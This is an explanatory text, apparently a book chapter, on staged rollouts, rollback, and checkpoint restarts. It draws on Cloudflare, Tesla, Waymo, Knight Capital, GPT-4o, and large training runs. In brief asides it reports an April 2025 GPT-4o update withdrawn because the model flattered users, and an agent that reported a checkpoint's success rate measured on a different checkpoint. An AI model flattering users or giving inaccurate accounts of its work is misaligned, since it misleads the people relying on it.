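Cloudflare sent the bot file out so quickly because attackers change their tactics and an old file catches fewer of them. Speed matters most when a change closes a security hole that attackers already know about, because every user waiting for a later stage remains exposed.

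Suppose a fix goes to 1%, then 10%, then 50% of a service, with a day at each stage before everyone gets it. The unprotected shares are 99%, 90% and 50%, so the rollout is equivalent to leaving the whole service unprotected for 2.39 days. With one-hour stages, that falls to 2.39 hours.

The operator can compare this with the damage from a faulty fix. If there is a 2% chance that the fix breaks the service for ten hours, at 100,000 euros an hour, releasing it to everyone at once has an expected cost of 20,000 euros. Catching the fault at the 1% stage saves 99% of that, or 19,800 euros. One-hour stages are therefore worthwhile unless the open hole costs more than about 8,300 euros an hour (19,800 ÷ 2.39), as it easily could if criminals are using it to empty bank accounts. The calculation assumes that an hour at 1% will reveal the fault, which is reasonable for a crash but not for a slight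 loss of quality.

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, while its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The change let Cloudflare's firewall inspect up to 1 megabyte of each request instead of 128 kilobytes. The engineers noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool then, so they switched it off through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

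Cloudflare (2025) explains that switching off the tool triggered a bug that had existed for years in the older traffic software. Engineers had often used the same kill switch, but never on that type of rule. The outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the company's web traffic. The urgent change was going out in stages, while the decision to turn off the tool, which could have waited, was carried out through the fast route. Once a fast route exists, people will also use it for changes that don't need it.

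Two weeks later, Cloudflare concluded in its resilience plan that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". In 2026, it reported that it had built Snapstone, a system that packages configuration changes and releases them gradually, with health checks and automatic rollback. Most of Cloudflare's internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

For some services, Cloudflare also varies the speed of a release by type of customer. Updates reach free customers first and the most critical groups later and more slowly. Free customers therefore bear more of the risk, and a fault in a paid feature may go unnoticed at first because they may not use that feature. This order is easier to defend for web hosting than for a medical chatbot, where a person's ability to pay doesn't indicate how well they could cope with a wrong answer.

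An operator still needs a way to act quickly in an emergency. During both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, its own security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. The company has since created backup access for 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using it in a drill in April 2026. CrowdStrike gives customers some control over when they receive updates, so a hospital can delay a new rule file while a bank under attack takes it immediately. A customer who delays every update is less protected.

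Spreading a change over time helps even without a planned canary, but only if somebody is watching. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new cleanup task meant to remove only the blocks of internet addresses that customers no longer wanted Cloudflare to handle. Because of a badly formed query, it began removing all the blocks. The task worked through the list gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks. Service fully recovered about five hours after the first withdrawals. The task was part of Cloudflare's work to make its changes safer, but the health checks that might have stopped it automatically were not yet in place.

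## Rolling back a released system

An operator who finds a fault after release can respond in four ways. Rollback is the best known, although Microsoft's engineers used it in only about 15% of the severe incidents in their generative AI services.

| Response | What the operator does | When it suits | Main weakness |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Roll back | Returns to a known-good version | The fault arrived with a recent update | The old version may no longer fit the data and requests around it |
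| Fix forward | Releases a corrected version | Engineers understand the fault | New code goes out in a hurry |
| Switch off one feature | Disables the faulty part and keeps the rest | The feature has its own switch | Users lose whatever the feature did well |
| Restrict operation | Runs the system in fewer places or with fewer powers | No good version exists | The fault remains, and the operator has to know where it is dangerous |

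Suppose an update makes the parts dealer's assistant overpay refunds by 300 euros an hour. Rolling back takes half an hour, so it costs 150 euros in overpayments. Correcting the new version takes two hours per attempt, and each attempt has a 60% chance of working. The dealer should expect to need 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 attempts, which take 3.3 hours and cost 1,000 euros. Rolling back first is therefore cheaper unless it causes more than 850 euros of other damage. The dealer can also set the payment key's limit to zero within a minute, which stops the overpayments while it decides.

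### Tesla's beta release of October 2021

Tesla used three of the four responses in one weekend. It described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), which it filed with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Late on Saturday 23 October, Tesla sent new software to a limited group of drivers testing its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance beta. By the next morning, owners were reporting false collision warnings and cars that braked for no reason.

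The fault appeared when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of its two computer chips sleeps. The chips failed to communicate properly, so the neural networks that process video on the sleeping chip ran less consistently. They could then output a negative speed for a nearby vehicle, which set off the warning or the brakes. The fault would not have appeared in a test drive of a car that had never entered standby.

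Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On the others, it disabled collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, restored the nearest available version, or did both. By that evening, engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight, began sending it out on Monday morning, and turned the features back on in the cars that received it.

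The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla received 39 reports that were or might be related, and knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla could correct the fault quickly because its engineers could trigger it on demand, which is rarely possible when a language model's answers have become slightly worse. Switching off emergency braking also created a risk, because for up to a day some drivers would have had no automatic braking in a real emergency.

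Sometimes a rollback would undo too much. In October 2020, Tesla introduced a "rolling stop" function in the same beta. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on that function, Tesla met with the agency twice in January 2022 and then decided to disable it starting with the next releases. Going back to the last version without it would have undone 15 months of other changes.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions

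Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had a harder problem in 2026 because its older software had the same fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers the first episode. In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's Field Safety Committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving.

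Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. Freeway driving in the Bay Area did not resume until about the end of July, according to Barmann (2026), *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

The correction was not enough. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A day later, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were holding back traffic. This time California's regulator acted first and banned the cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, which it had offered in five of its 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

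Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for it on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo's only remedy was still to keep its cars off freeways. A rollback would not have helped, because cars running the software from before June had also driven into construction zones.

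An older recall is another reason to be wary of declaring a fault fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. Every affected car had received new software by the time Waymo filed the report, but in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations under investigation came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

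A restriction on where the vehicles can drive needs its own test for when to lift it. Lane closures vary from night to night, so a few weeks without incidents are weak evidence that the new software is safe. It would make more sense to reopen freeways to the vehicles one area at a time, after the software has handled recordings of every known incident.

Restriction also works better for cars than for chatbots. A map shows which roads are freeways, so the car can reliably avoid them. If the dealer limits the assistant to delivery questions, another program has to recognise those questions, and it will make mistakes. Removing the refund tool is more dependable because it doesn't depend on interpreting the customer's email.

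### Knight Capital, where removing the new code made things worse

On 1 August 2012, the automated order router at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, bought and sold hundreds of millions of shares by mistake. The router was an ordinary program with no learned model. The following account comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

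Knight's router took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until the parent was filled. A function called Power Peg had once done this job. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the part that counted the shares already traded. After that change, Power Peg no longer stopped when the parent order was filled, but nobody tested for this.

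In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work.

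From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders even after it had filled the parent orders.

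Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so further parent orders activated it there too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. Getting rid of these positions cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's order does not give the time of the rollback or its share of the loss.

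The old code had been harmless in July because no order carried the flag that activated it. By August, orders did carry the flag, and they continued to do so after Knight rolled its servers back to the old code. Knight could have rolled back safely if it had first stopped accepting orders for the new programme, or it could have disconnected the router from the market. The SEC found that Knight's technical staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

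An automatic limit would have been faster than any of these decisions. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could stop trading. At the average rate, the router would have passed it in less than a second. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case.

### Preparing for a rollback

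Before moving users back to a known-good version, the operator should check that it can handle current requests by sending it a few, including some that use whatever the new version introduced. One test order with the flag set, sent to a server disconnected from the market, might have shown Knight's engineers that the old version would mishandle such orders.

The old version also has to be able to read data that the new one wrote. Engineers can arrange this by splitting a change of format into two releases. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second goes wrong, the first can take over and read all the data. Rolling back two releases is unsafe because the version before them can't read the new format. The operator should document this, since somebody in a hurry may try it.

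An operator can lose the spare capacity needed for a rollback without deciding to give it up. Suppose the old model needed ten servers and the new one needs six. A month after the update, the operator has probably found another use for the other four. After a rollback, the old model would have to carry full traffic on six of the ten servers it needs, and the resulting overload could do more damage than the fault that prompted the rollback.

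Someone needs the authority to order the rollback without calling a meeting. Waymo's committee met one day after the May incidents, but it didn't begin meeting about the first April incident until nine days after. Even a day is too slow for faults that cost money every minute. The dealer could give whoever is on duty a standing rule to switch back, and explain later, if the assistant pays two refunds against policy within an hour.

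Staff should also rehearse the rollback and clean up afterwards. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery with made-up data. On Monday morning one trading desk was still using that data to quote prices, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight then added a check of the test data to its list and made two changes to the system involved, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

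### What a rollback leaves as it is

| What remains | Example | What the operator can do |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Stored memories | The faulty version's note that a workshop always gets free shipping | Mark every note with the version that wrote it, then review those from the faulty period |
| Data written by the new version | Return records in a format that the old version misreads | Convert them before the old version starts |
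| Actions already taken | Refunds paid, promises emailed | List them and correct each one separately |
| Customers' adapted prompts | Instructions that a customer rewrote for the new model | Warn customers, and keep each prompt with the model it was written for |
| Copies of released weights | A model that thousands of people have downloaded | Publish a warning and a better version |

The dealer could run into the problem in the fourth row. After the hosting company's last update, the dealer's staff deleted the repeat of the instruction to ask for order numbers, because the new model needed to be told only once. If the hosting company goes back to the old model on a Sunday night, the assistant will fail to ask for order numbers on Monday morning. The hosting company will have restored the model it intended to, and its own tests will look fine.

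A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded, even by taking down the download page. Anyone with a copy can keep running it and can remove its safeguards. Publishing weights is therefore the only kind of release for which every check must be finished beforehand.

The actions a system has already taken are often the most expensive thing left after a rollback. Knight still held the shares after its router stopped. The dealer may be able to ask for an overpaid refund back, but a customer who received a written promise may have a right to keep the money. If there is a record of which version took each action, staff at least know where to look.

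### Old versions and their security holes

Rolling back also restores the weaknesses that later versions repaired. In a *downgrade attack*, an attacker exploits this by forcing a system to install an outdated version. Suppose version 14 of the software in the dealer's robot arm accepts commands without a password, and version 15 requires one. An attacker sends the arm a copy of version 14, which has a genuine digital signature because the manufacturer released it. If the arm checks only the signature, it will accept the old version.

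To prevent this, the manufacturer gives each release a security number and signs the number together with the software. The arm stores the lowest number it will accept in a protected counter that can only go up. Version 14 has security number 5 and version 15 has 6, so once the counter reaches 6, the arm rejects version 14, even from the manufacturer.

An attacker may instead keep the arm on an old version by blocking notice of the update. The usual defence is to put an expiry date on the signed list of current versions. If the arm hasn't received a new list by that date, it raises an alarm or stops accepting updates until it does.

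These protections can also block a legitimate rollback. If version 16 makes the gripper crush parcels, the dealer can go back to version 15, which has the same security number, but not to version 14, which has a lower one. Manufacturers should therefore raise the number only when a release fixes a serious vulnerability, and the arm should raise its counter only after the new version has run properly for a while. Android phones work in a similar way. If version 15 is also unusable, the manufacturer can add the security fix to the code of version 14 and release it as version 17. This takes longer than switching back, so it is worth preparing in advance.

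Many providers of hosted models let customers choose among several versions by name. An attacker cannot force an old version onto servers the provider controls, but can choose the offered version with the weakest defences. Every old version that a provider still offers therefore needs current protection against known attacks.

The same goes for rolling back the dealer's assistant. If staff restore everything from a saved copy, they may also restore last month's refund filter, which misses a newer fraud, and a spending limit they have since lowered. It is better to restore only the old model and prompt and keep the newest filter, limits and list of cancelled keys, though someone still has to test that combination.

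### GPT-4o's return and second retirement

Users can also object to losing a version that the developer considers obsolete. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* recounts that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. GPT-5 stayed in place. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

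Such protests show that people have lost something they valued, but they are weak evidence about which model is safer. OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it flattered users, and a person may well grow fond of a model because it agrees with them. The better argument for the reversal is that OpenAI had given people no time to adapt.

OpenAI handled the second retirement more gradually, announcing on 29 January 2026 that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users still chose it, but that would be half a million people even at the 500 million weekly users ChatGPT had in April 2025. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* also describes a setting that lets organisations keep some older models for a limited transition period.

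Developers who used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API) kept it for longer. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (Digital Matters, 2026) lists GPT-4o's earliest version among 17 model names that OpenAI planned to switch off on 23 October 2026, along with versions that customers had fine-tuned. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reports that OpenAI did shut down old versions of GPT-4 and o1 on that date. OpenAI is due to remove the remaining GPT-4o models from the API on 14 January 2027, according to *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026).

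Some users are still campaigning to save GPT-4o. In October, one of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods (QbitAI, *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续*, 2026). This would free users from OpenAI's timetable for retiring it, but OpenAI could then never withdraw the model, even if somebody found a serious new way to misuse it.

### How long to keep an old version usable

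Keeping an old version ready to take traffic ties up servers, while storing it costs very little. Let c be the daily cost of keeping it ready, S the extra loss if the operator needs it and it isn't ready, and h(t) the chance that a fault calling for it comes to light on day t after the update. Keeping it ready pays as long as

h(t) × S > c

With c at 200 euros and S at 40,000 euros, the old version should stay ready while the daily chance is above 0.5%. If the chance starts at 4% and halves every week, it reaches 0.5% after three weeks. Slow faults don't follow such a regular curve, so the old version should stay ready longer after an update that changes memory.

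After that, the operator can move the old version to storage. Storing a 140-gigabyte model costs $2.80 a month at an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte. Developers seem to keep most of their old models. Caswell (2026) found in *Where do old AI models go when they die?* that retirement almost never means complete deletion, and that at least one company keeps its old models in cold storage.

To restore an earlier version, the operator needs its inference software, harness, safeguards and last test results as well as its stored weights. New processors may not run the old software. Loading the stored version every few months and repeating a short test would show whether it still works and how many hours the process takes.

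An old model's safeguards usually become outdated before its weights become unusable. Engineers have to update its filters when someone finds a new attack, and maintain its probes separately from its successor's. Once they stop, the version is no longer fit to serve the public, even if its weights still load. The operator should give the model and its safeguards the same end date and remove the version from the list of rollback targets on that day.

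Developers still have reasons to keep an old version for study. An investigator who wants to know why an assistant gave dangerous advice months earlier needs the exact model, prompt and filter that were running at the time. The old version can be kept on an isolated machine with no customers and no payment key. Any stored copy could be stolen, so a developer of powerful models should keep few copies and guard them as closely as its newest weights.

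The dealer has less control over rollback, because the hosting company decides when to withdraw the old model. Staff should note the withdrawal date as soon as the company announces it and move to the new model well before then. If they wait until the last day and find a fault a week later, they can release a fix, turn off a feature or restrict the assistant, but they can't return to the old model.

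## Restarting a training run from a checkpoint

Developers also go back to saved versions while a model is still in training. A large run uses thousands of GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) together for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. Engineers then replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since it was saved.

### What a checkpoint has to contain

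A restarted training run can continue as if it had not been interrupted only if it recovers its weights, optimiser state, position in the learning-rate schedule, random-number generator states and place in the data. It cannot resume without the weights, but if one of the others is missing or wrong, it may continue and appear normal.

The optimiser state matters because of how Adam, the usual optimiser, sizes its steps. For each weight w, Adam computes a gradient g, which measures how the loss would change if w changed. It keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out small corrections, each step is

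w ← w − η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate. If a weight's gradients keep changing sign, m stays near zero and the weight barely moves. After a restart with empty averages, Adam has only one gradient to go on, so m = g, v = g², and m / √v is either +1 or −1. Every weight then moves by the full learning rate, however weak the reason. *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can build other agents, describes an agent that created a fresh optimiser for every training cycle and took one step in each. After three such steps, its model was no better than the untrained one.

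Engineers can discard the optimiser state safely if they plan for it. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes doing so when a model with 375 billion weights moved to a new data mixture. The engineers cut the learning rate to a ten-thousandth of its peak and raised it again over 1,000 steps, which gave the optimiser's running averages time to rebuild.

Resuming at the wrong position in the learning-rate schedule makes the training steps too large or too small. The smallest K2-Horizon model ended its main training at a tenth of its peak learning rate, so restarting the schedule near the end of training could have made its steps ten times too large. Resuming at the wrong place in the data is harder to notice. The large K2-Horizon model read about 34 million tokens per step. If it had resumed at step 100,000 but started again from the beginning of the data, it could have read 3.4 trillion tokens a second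 time, and its loss would have looked better than it should.

Random seeds affect the order of the data, among other things. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, fine-tuned the same model twice on mathematics questions, changing only the seed that shuffled the questions. The two models had accuracies of 37% and 39% but gave different answers to 57% of the test questions. A run that resumes with a new seed may therefore produce a model with similar accuracy but many different answers. Restoring the seed doesn't always help, because the same seed can produce different numbers on a newer generation of hardware, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection.

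### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let δ be the time one save takes, M the average time between failures and T the interval between saves. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval, so the share of time lost is about

δ / T + T / (2M)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives the standard rule, known as the Young/Daly formula:

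T = √(2δM)

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training at Meta, an average of one every 186 minutes. If each save stops training for one minute, the best interval between saves is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Saving then takes about 5% of the time, and repeating lost work takes another 5%. Meta also had 47 planned interruptions, but engineers can save just before those.

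*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers training on 504 GPUs. In 2026, Reflection reported 103 recoveries in 20.2 days of training Beam, a model with 501 billion weights.

| Run | GPUs | Time between failures | GPU-hours per failure | Best interval for a one-minute save |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 | 19 minutes |
| 504-GPU run (2026) | 504 | 56.2 hours | 28,000 | 82 minutes |
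| Beam (2026) | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 | 24 minutes |

The two newer runs had almost the same failure rate per GPU. This fits the finding, cited in *SPARe* (2026), that the time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. The lower rate for Llama 3 may be partly due to a different definition of failure.

Some published failure counts are not usable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance trained productively on 9,600 GPUs for 97% of a three-month period and detected about 44,000 failures, or one every three minutes. To lose only 3% of its time at that rate, a single run would have to recover from each failure in about five seconds, so the count probably covers many jobs.

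Saving checkpoints at an interval somewhat off the optimum wastes little time. In its first phase, the 504-GPU run saved every 2.2 hours, about three times the optimal interval, which wasted only about 1% of its time. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives the same rule for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, whose developers saved every 48 minutes.

Newer systems spend less time saving checkpoints, so restarting now causes more delay than saving. Beam's engineers copied each checkpoint into ordinary memory and had a separate program write it to storage while training continued, with almost no delay. But after a failure, the run typically needed 10 minutes to complete its first new step and 50 minutes to get back to 95% of its normal speed. In 19 cases it crashed again before it was back to full speed. These slow periods reduced the run's average computing efficiency by about a seventh.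 *Leto* (2026) estimates that at a projected future failure rate, even 88-second recoveries would take up 10.6% of a run, which implies a failure about every 14 minutes.

### Going back after a loss spike

Engineers also return to a checkpoint when the loss suddenly jumps, even if nothing has crashed. For example, according to *COPUS* (2026), the developers of Google's PaLM saw roughly 20 such spikes, and each time they went back about 100 steps and skipped the data that had set off the spike.

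One known cause of loss spikes is a lag in v, Adam's running average of squared gradients. If the gradients suddenly grow, v is slow to catch up, so Adam divides by too small a number and takes steps that are too large. This explains why the same data can be harmless at one moment and harmful at another. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) likewise attributes spikes to particular combinations of data and optimiser state. The model's developers therefore skip the affected update but return the data to a later batch so the model still learns from it. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), it is still an open question whether the lag in v explains the spikes in the largest runs.

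Restarting from a recent checkpoint may only repeat the problem. Near step 199,555 of the large K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Over ten resumes, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the point without trouble. About a thousand steps later it got stuck again, and an automatic monitor resumed it from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before going back to an earlier one got it through. The developers chose not to limit these repeats because they treat them as a signal that an engineer should step in. That works only if someone is watching, since every repeat uses the whole cluster.

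Skipping data can also postpone a failure without preventing it, as Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) found in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* when they skipped the triggering batches and restored the optimiser state in small models. They also describe "time-bomb" spikes, in which a run looks healthy for most of its length and then deteriorates permanently. The model's scores for possible next words drift to large values, and 16-bit numbers have too few digits to preserve the differences between them. Computing the last layer with 32-bit numbers prevented the failure over the lengths tested. A checkpoint from before such a spike may therefore already contain the problem, even though its loss looks normal.

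### Hardware errors that end up in the checkpoint

A faulty processor sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*. Ma and colleagues note that Meta blamed it for six interruptions in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

Researchers obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for computing errors, and trained identical models on each faulty machine and a healthy one. In pre-training, the loss curves looked the same, but the weights drifted apart. One machine made no errors until step 450. Two others made the most errors in the first few steps, which the researchers attribute tentatively to the heavier load during startup. If they are right, each restart raises the risk of errors on weak hardware.

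Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines were as accurate as the healthy machine's model, even though their weights drifted. Their answers differed from that model's no more than they would have with a new shuffling seed. But on one faulty machine, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning on a reading test, and the final model got every question wrong, while the healthy machine's model scored 91%.

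The most visible errors may do the least lasting damage. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in two small models during training. Errors in the values that attention combines caused large jumps in the loss, which then faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each earlier token counts, barely changed the loss at first but caused the largest deviation by the end. To guard against errors, the researchers computed the queries and keys twice and compared the results, and used checks that need less computation elsewhere. These measures slowed training by 1.65% to 6.76%.

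Once a training run has saved corrupted weights, restarting from the latest checkpoint reloads them. Engineers need a checkpoint from before the fault began, which they may have deleted. K2-Horizon's engineers saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but usually kept only those from every 5,000th step in the long term. If they had found that a machine had been faulty for 3,000 steps, they might have had to go back as many as 8,000 steps to reach a checkpoint from before the fault.

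Replacement machines need testing too. Reflection ran a stress test of at least two hours on each repaired machine before using it again. An operator can also repeat a few steps from the same checkpoint on different machines of the same type. If the software makes the calculation fully repeatable, any difference in the results points to a fault.

### Recovering half-finished episodes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training changes the model based on a score called the reward. When the model is an agent, each attempt, or *episode*, may involve dozens of commands that alter files and start programs. A training checkpoint does not include the commands, the altered files or the running programs.

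Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, describe a system that recovers episodes as well. They define a consistent point in an episode as

P = (L, F, R)

where L is the model's conversation, F the files and R the running programs, all from the same moment. If the system restores L but not F, the model may refer to a file that no longer exists. If a command was interrupted, running it again may repeat an effect that had already happened. Belayer therefore pauses the environment between commands, saves the files and programs together, and links them to the matching conversation. After a failure it restores all three and lets the model choose its next action afresh.

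Belayer does much of its saving while the model is generating its next response, when the environment would be idle anyway. It saves only if the work at risk, multiplied by the chance of a failure, exceeds the expected delay from saving. The Young/Daly formula uses the same trade-off, but Belayer recalculates it after every command. In a test with frequent failures, starting episodes over increased their total running time by 48.7%, compared with 1.5% for Belayer. All 593 test sequences that were interrupted at random moments ended in the correct state.

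The model can also learn something false from failures. In one example, researchers made the environment run out of memory. The model received the error message as if it were part of the task, began looking for a memory problem and missed the real bug. Faults injected with a probability of 0.5% affected about 9% of episodes, because each episode has many steps.

Belayer's recovery covers only the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works, so it depends on the agent being unable to change outside services. Belayer also doesn't detect silent corruption.

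Simpler systems restart interrupted episodes from the original prompt, as Reflection did for Beam. This can favour short episodes. If failures occur at random, on average once every 100 minutes, a five-minute episode has a 95% chance of finishing without interruption and an hour-long one has a 55% chance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) warns of the same bias in evaluations, where a struggling agent runs longer and is more likely to be interrupted. Its solution is to discard and repeat the whole group of tasks, which would take a lot of compute in training. A restart also skews the first results towards short episodes. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes runs in which short episodes finished first, so the scheduler underestimated the length of the rest and the servers ran out of memory.

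The systems that judge episodes can also fail. In Beam's training, a second model could veto an apparent success, and if it didn't respond after several tries, the episode awaiting its review counted as failed. This fail-closed rule keeps Beam from being rewarded for unreviewed work, but during a long outage it would also count good work as failed.

### What a restart can do to behaviour

Engineers often combine a restart with changes to the code, as Reflection did when it relaunched Beam for the last fifth of its steps. A small mistake in such a change can reverse what the model learns. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a mistake of this kind, although it came from a reorganisation of the code and the paper doesn't mention a restart. The training was meant to maximise

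r − βD

where r is a reward learned from people's ratings, D measures how far the model has moved from ordinary text, and β sets the weight of that penalty. Reversing the whole expression would have rewarded the model for moving away from ordinary text and produced gibberish. But the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so in effect the model maximised −r − βD. It learned to write fluent text that people would rate as badly as possible. The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening.

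The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line. A check before each launch would take even less effort. Engineers could give the reward code a few texts that people like and a few they dislike, run some training steps, and confirm that the liked texts become more probable.

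Neighbouring checkpoints can differ considerably even without a bug. At one checkpoint of a small K2-Horizon model, scores fell by about 28 points on a broad multiple-choice exam and about 15 on school maths, with no corresponding jump in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. The developers noticed the drop because they were measuring those skills, and they would miss a similar drop in refusals of harmful requests if they measured only capability.

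Suppose a developer has three candidate checkpoints that score 71.0, 71.3 and 70.8 on a capability test with a random error of half a point. They refuse 97%, 91% and 96% of harmful requests, respectively. A developer who chooses by capability alone will pick the second, which refuses the fewest harmful requests, even though its higher capability score may be due to chance.

Safety results also shift between stages of training. In Reflection's safety-trained model, reinforcement learning raised refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms and lowered compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The next stage, which merged that model's behaviour with a more capable model's, lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. A developer who tested only before the merger would have overestimated how often the released model refuses harmful requests.

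These figures compare whole stages, so they don't show how much refusals vary from one checkpoint to the next. There is also little evidence on whether a faulty restart changes safety behaviour. Ma and colleagues measured loss and accuracy, and Xia and colleagues tracked loss in their experiments, so a model could have passed either study's tests and still have become easier to misuse. Until somebody measures this, developers should run the full safety tests on the exact checkpoint they intend to release. If they average several checkpoints, as K2-Horizon's developers did to create the starting point for a later stage, they should test the result as a new model.

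Developers also need to record which checkpoint file each result belongs to. The agent in *Singularity-Bench* that kept replacing its optimiser chose its final checkpoint because of a 50% success rate, but it had measured that rate on the previous checkpoint.

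## Resuming an agent after a crash or a rewind

A deployed agent may also restart from a saved copy after it has spent real money. Suppose a user asks an agent to transfer 500 dollars to Bob. The agent makes up a reference number, sends the transfer and asks a receipt service for confirmation. The service returns a garbled reply, and the agent crashes before recording the payment. The software restores the last checkpoint, saved before the transfer, so the task still looks open. The agent makes up a new reference number and pays again. Bob has now received 1,000 dollars, and the bank's records show two ordinary transfers.

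### Why the bank pays twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a standard protection against double payment fails for agents. An action is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a refund limit to 50 euros is idempotent, but paying 50 euros is not. A bank can make payments idempotent by having callers attach a unique number, called an *idempotency key*, to each payment. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the original result and moves no money.

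The key prevents a duplicate payment only if the caller sends the same key again. An ordinary program can save the key before it pays, or calculate it from the invoice number, and then repeat the request exactly after a restart. But a language model writes the request afresh, and may choose another key, reword the payment note or take the steps in a different order. Turning off the model's randomness doesn't prevent this, because small rounding differences can still change its output. If the key changes, the bank treats the request as a new payment.

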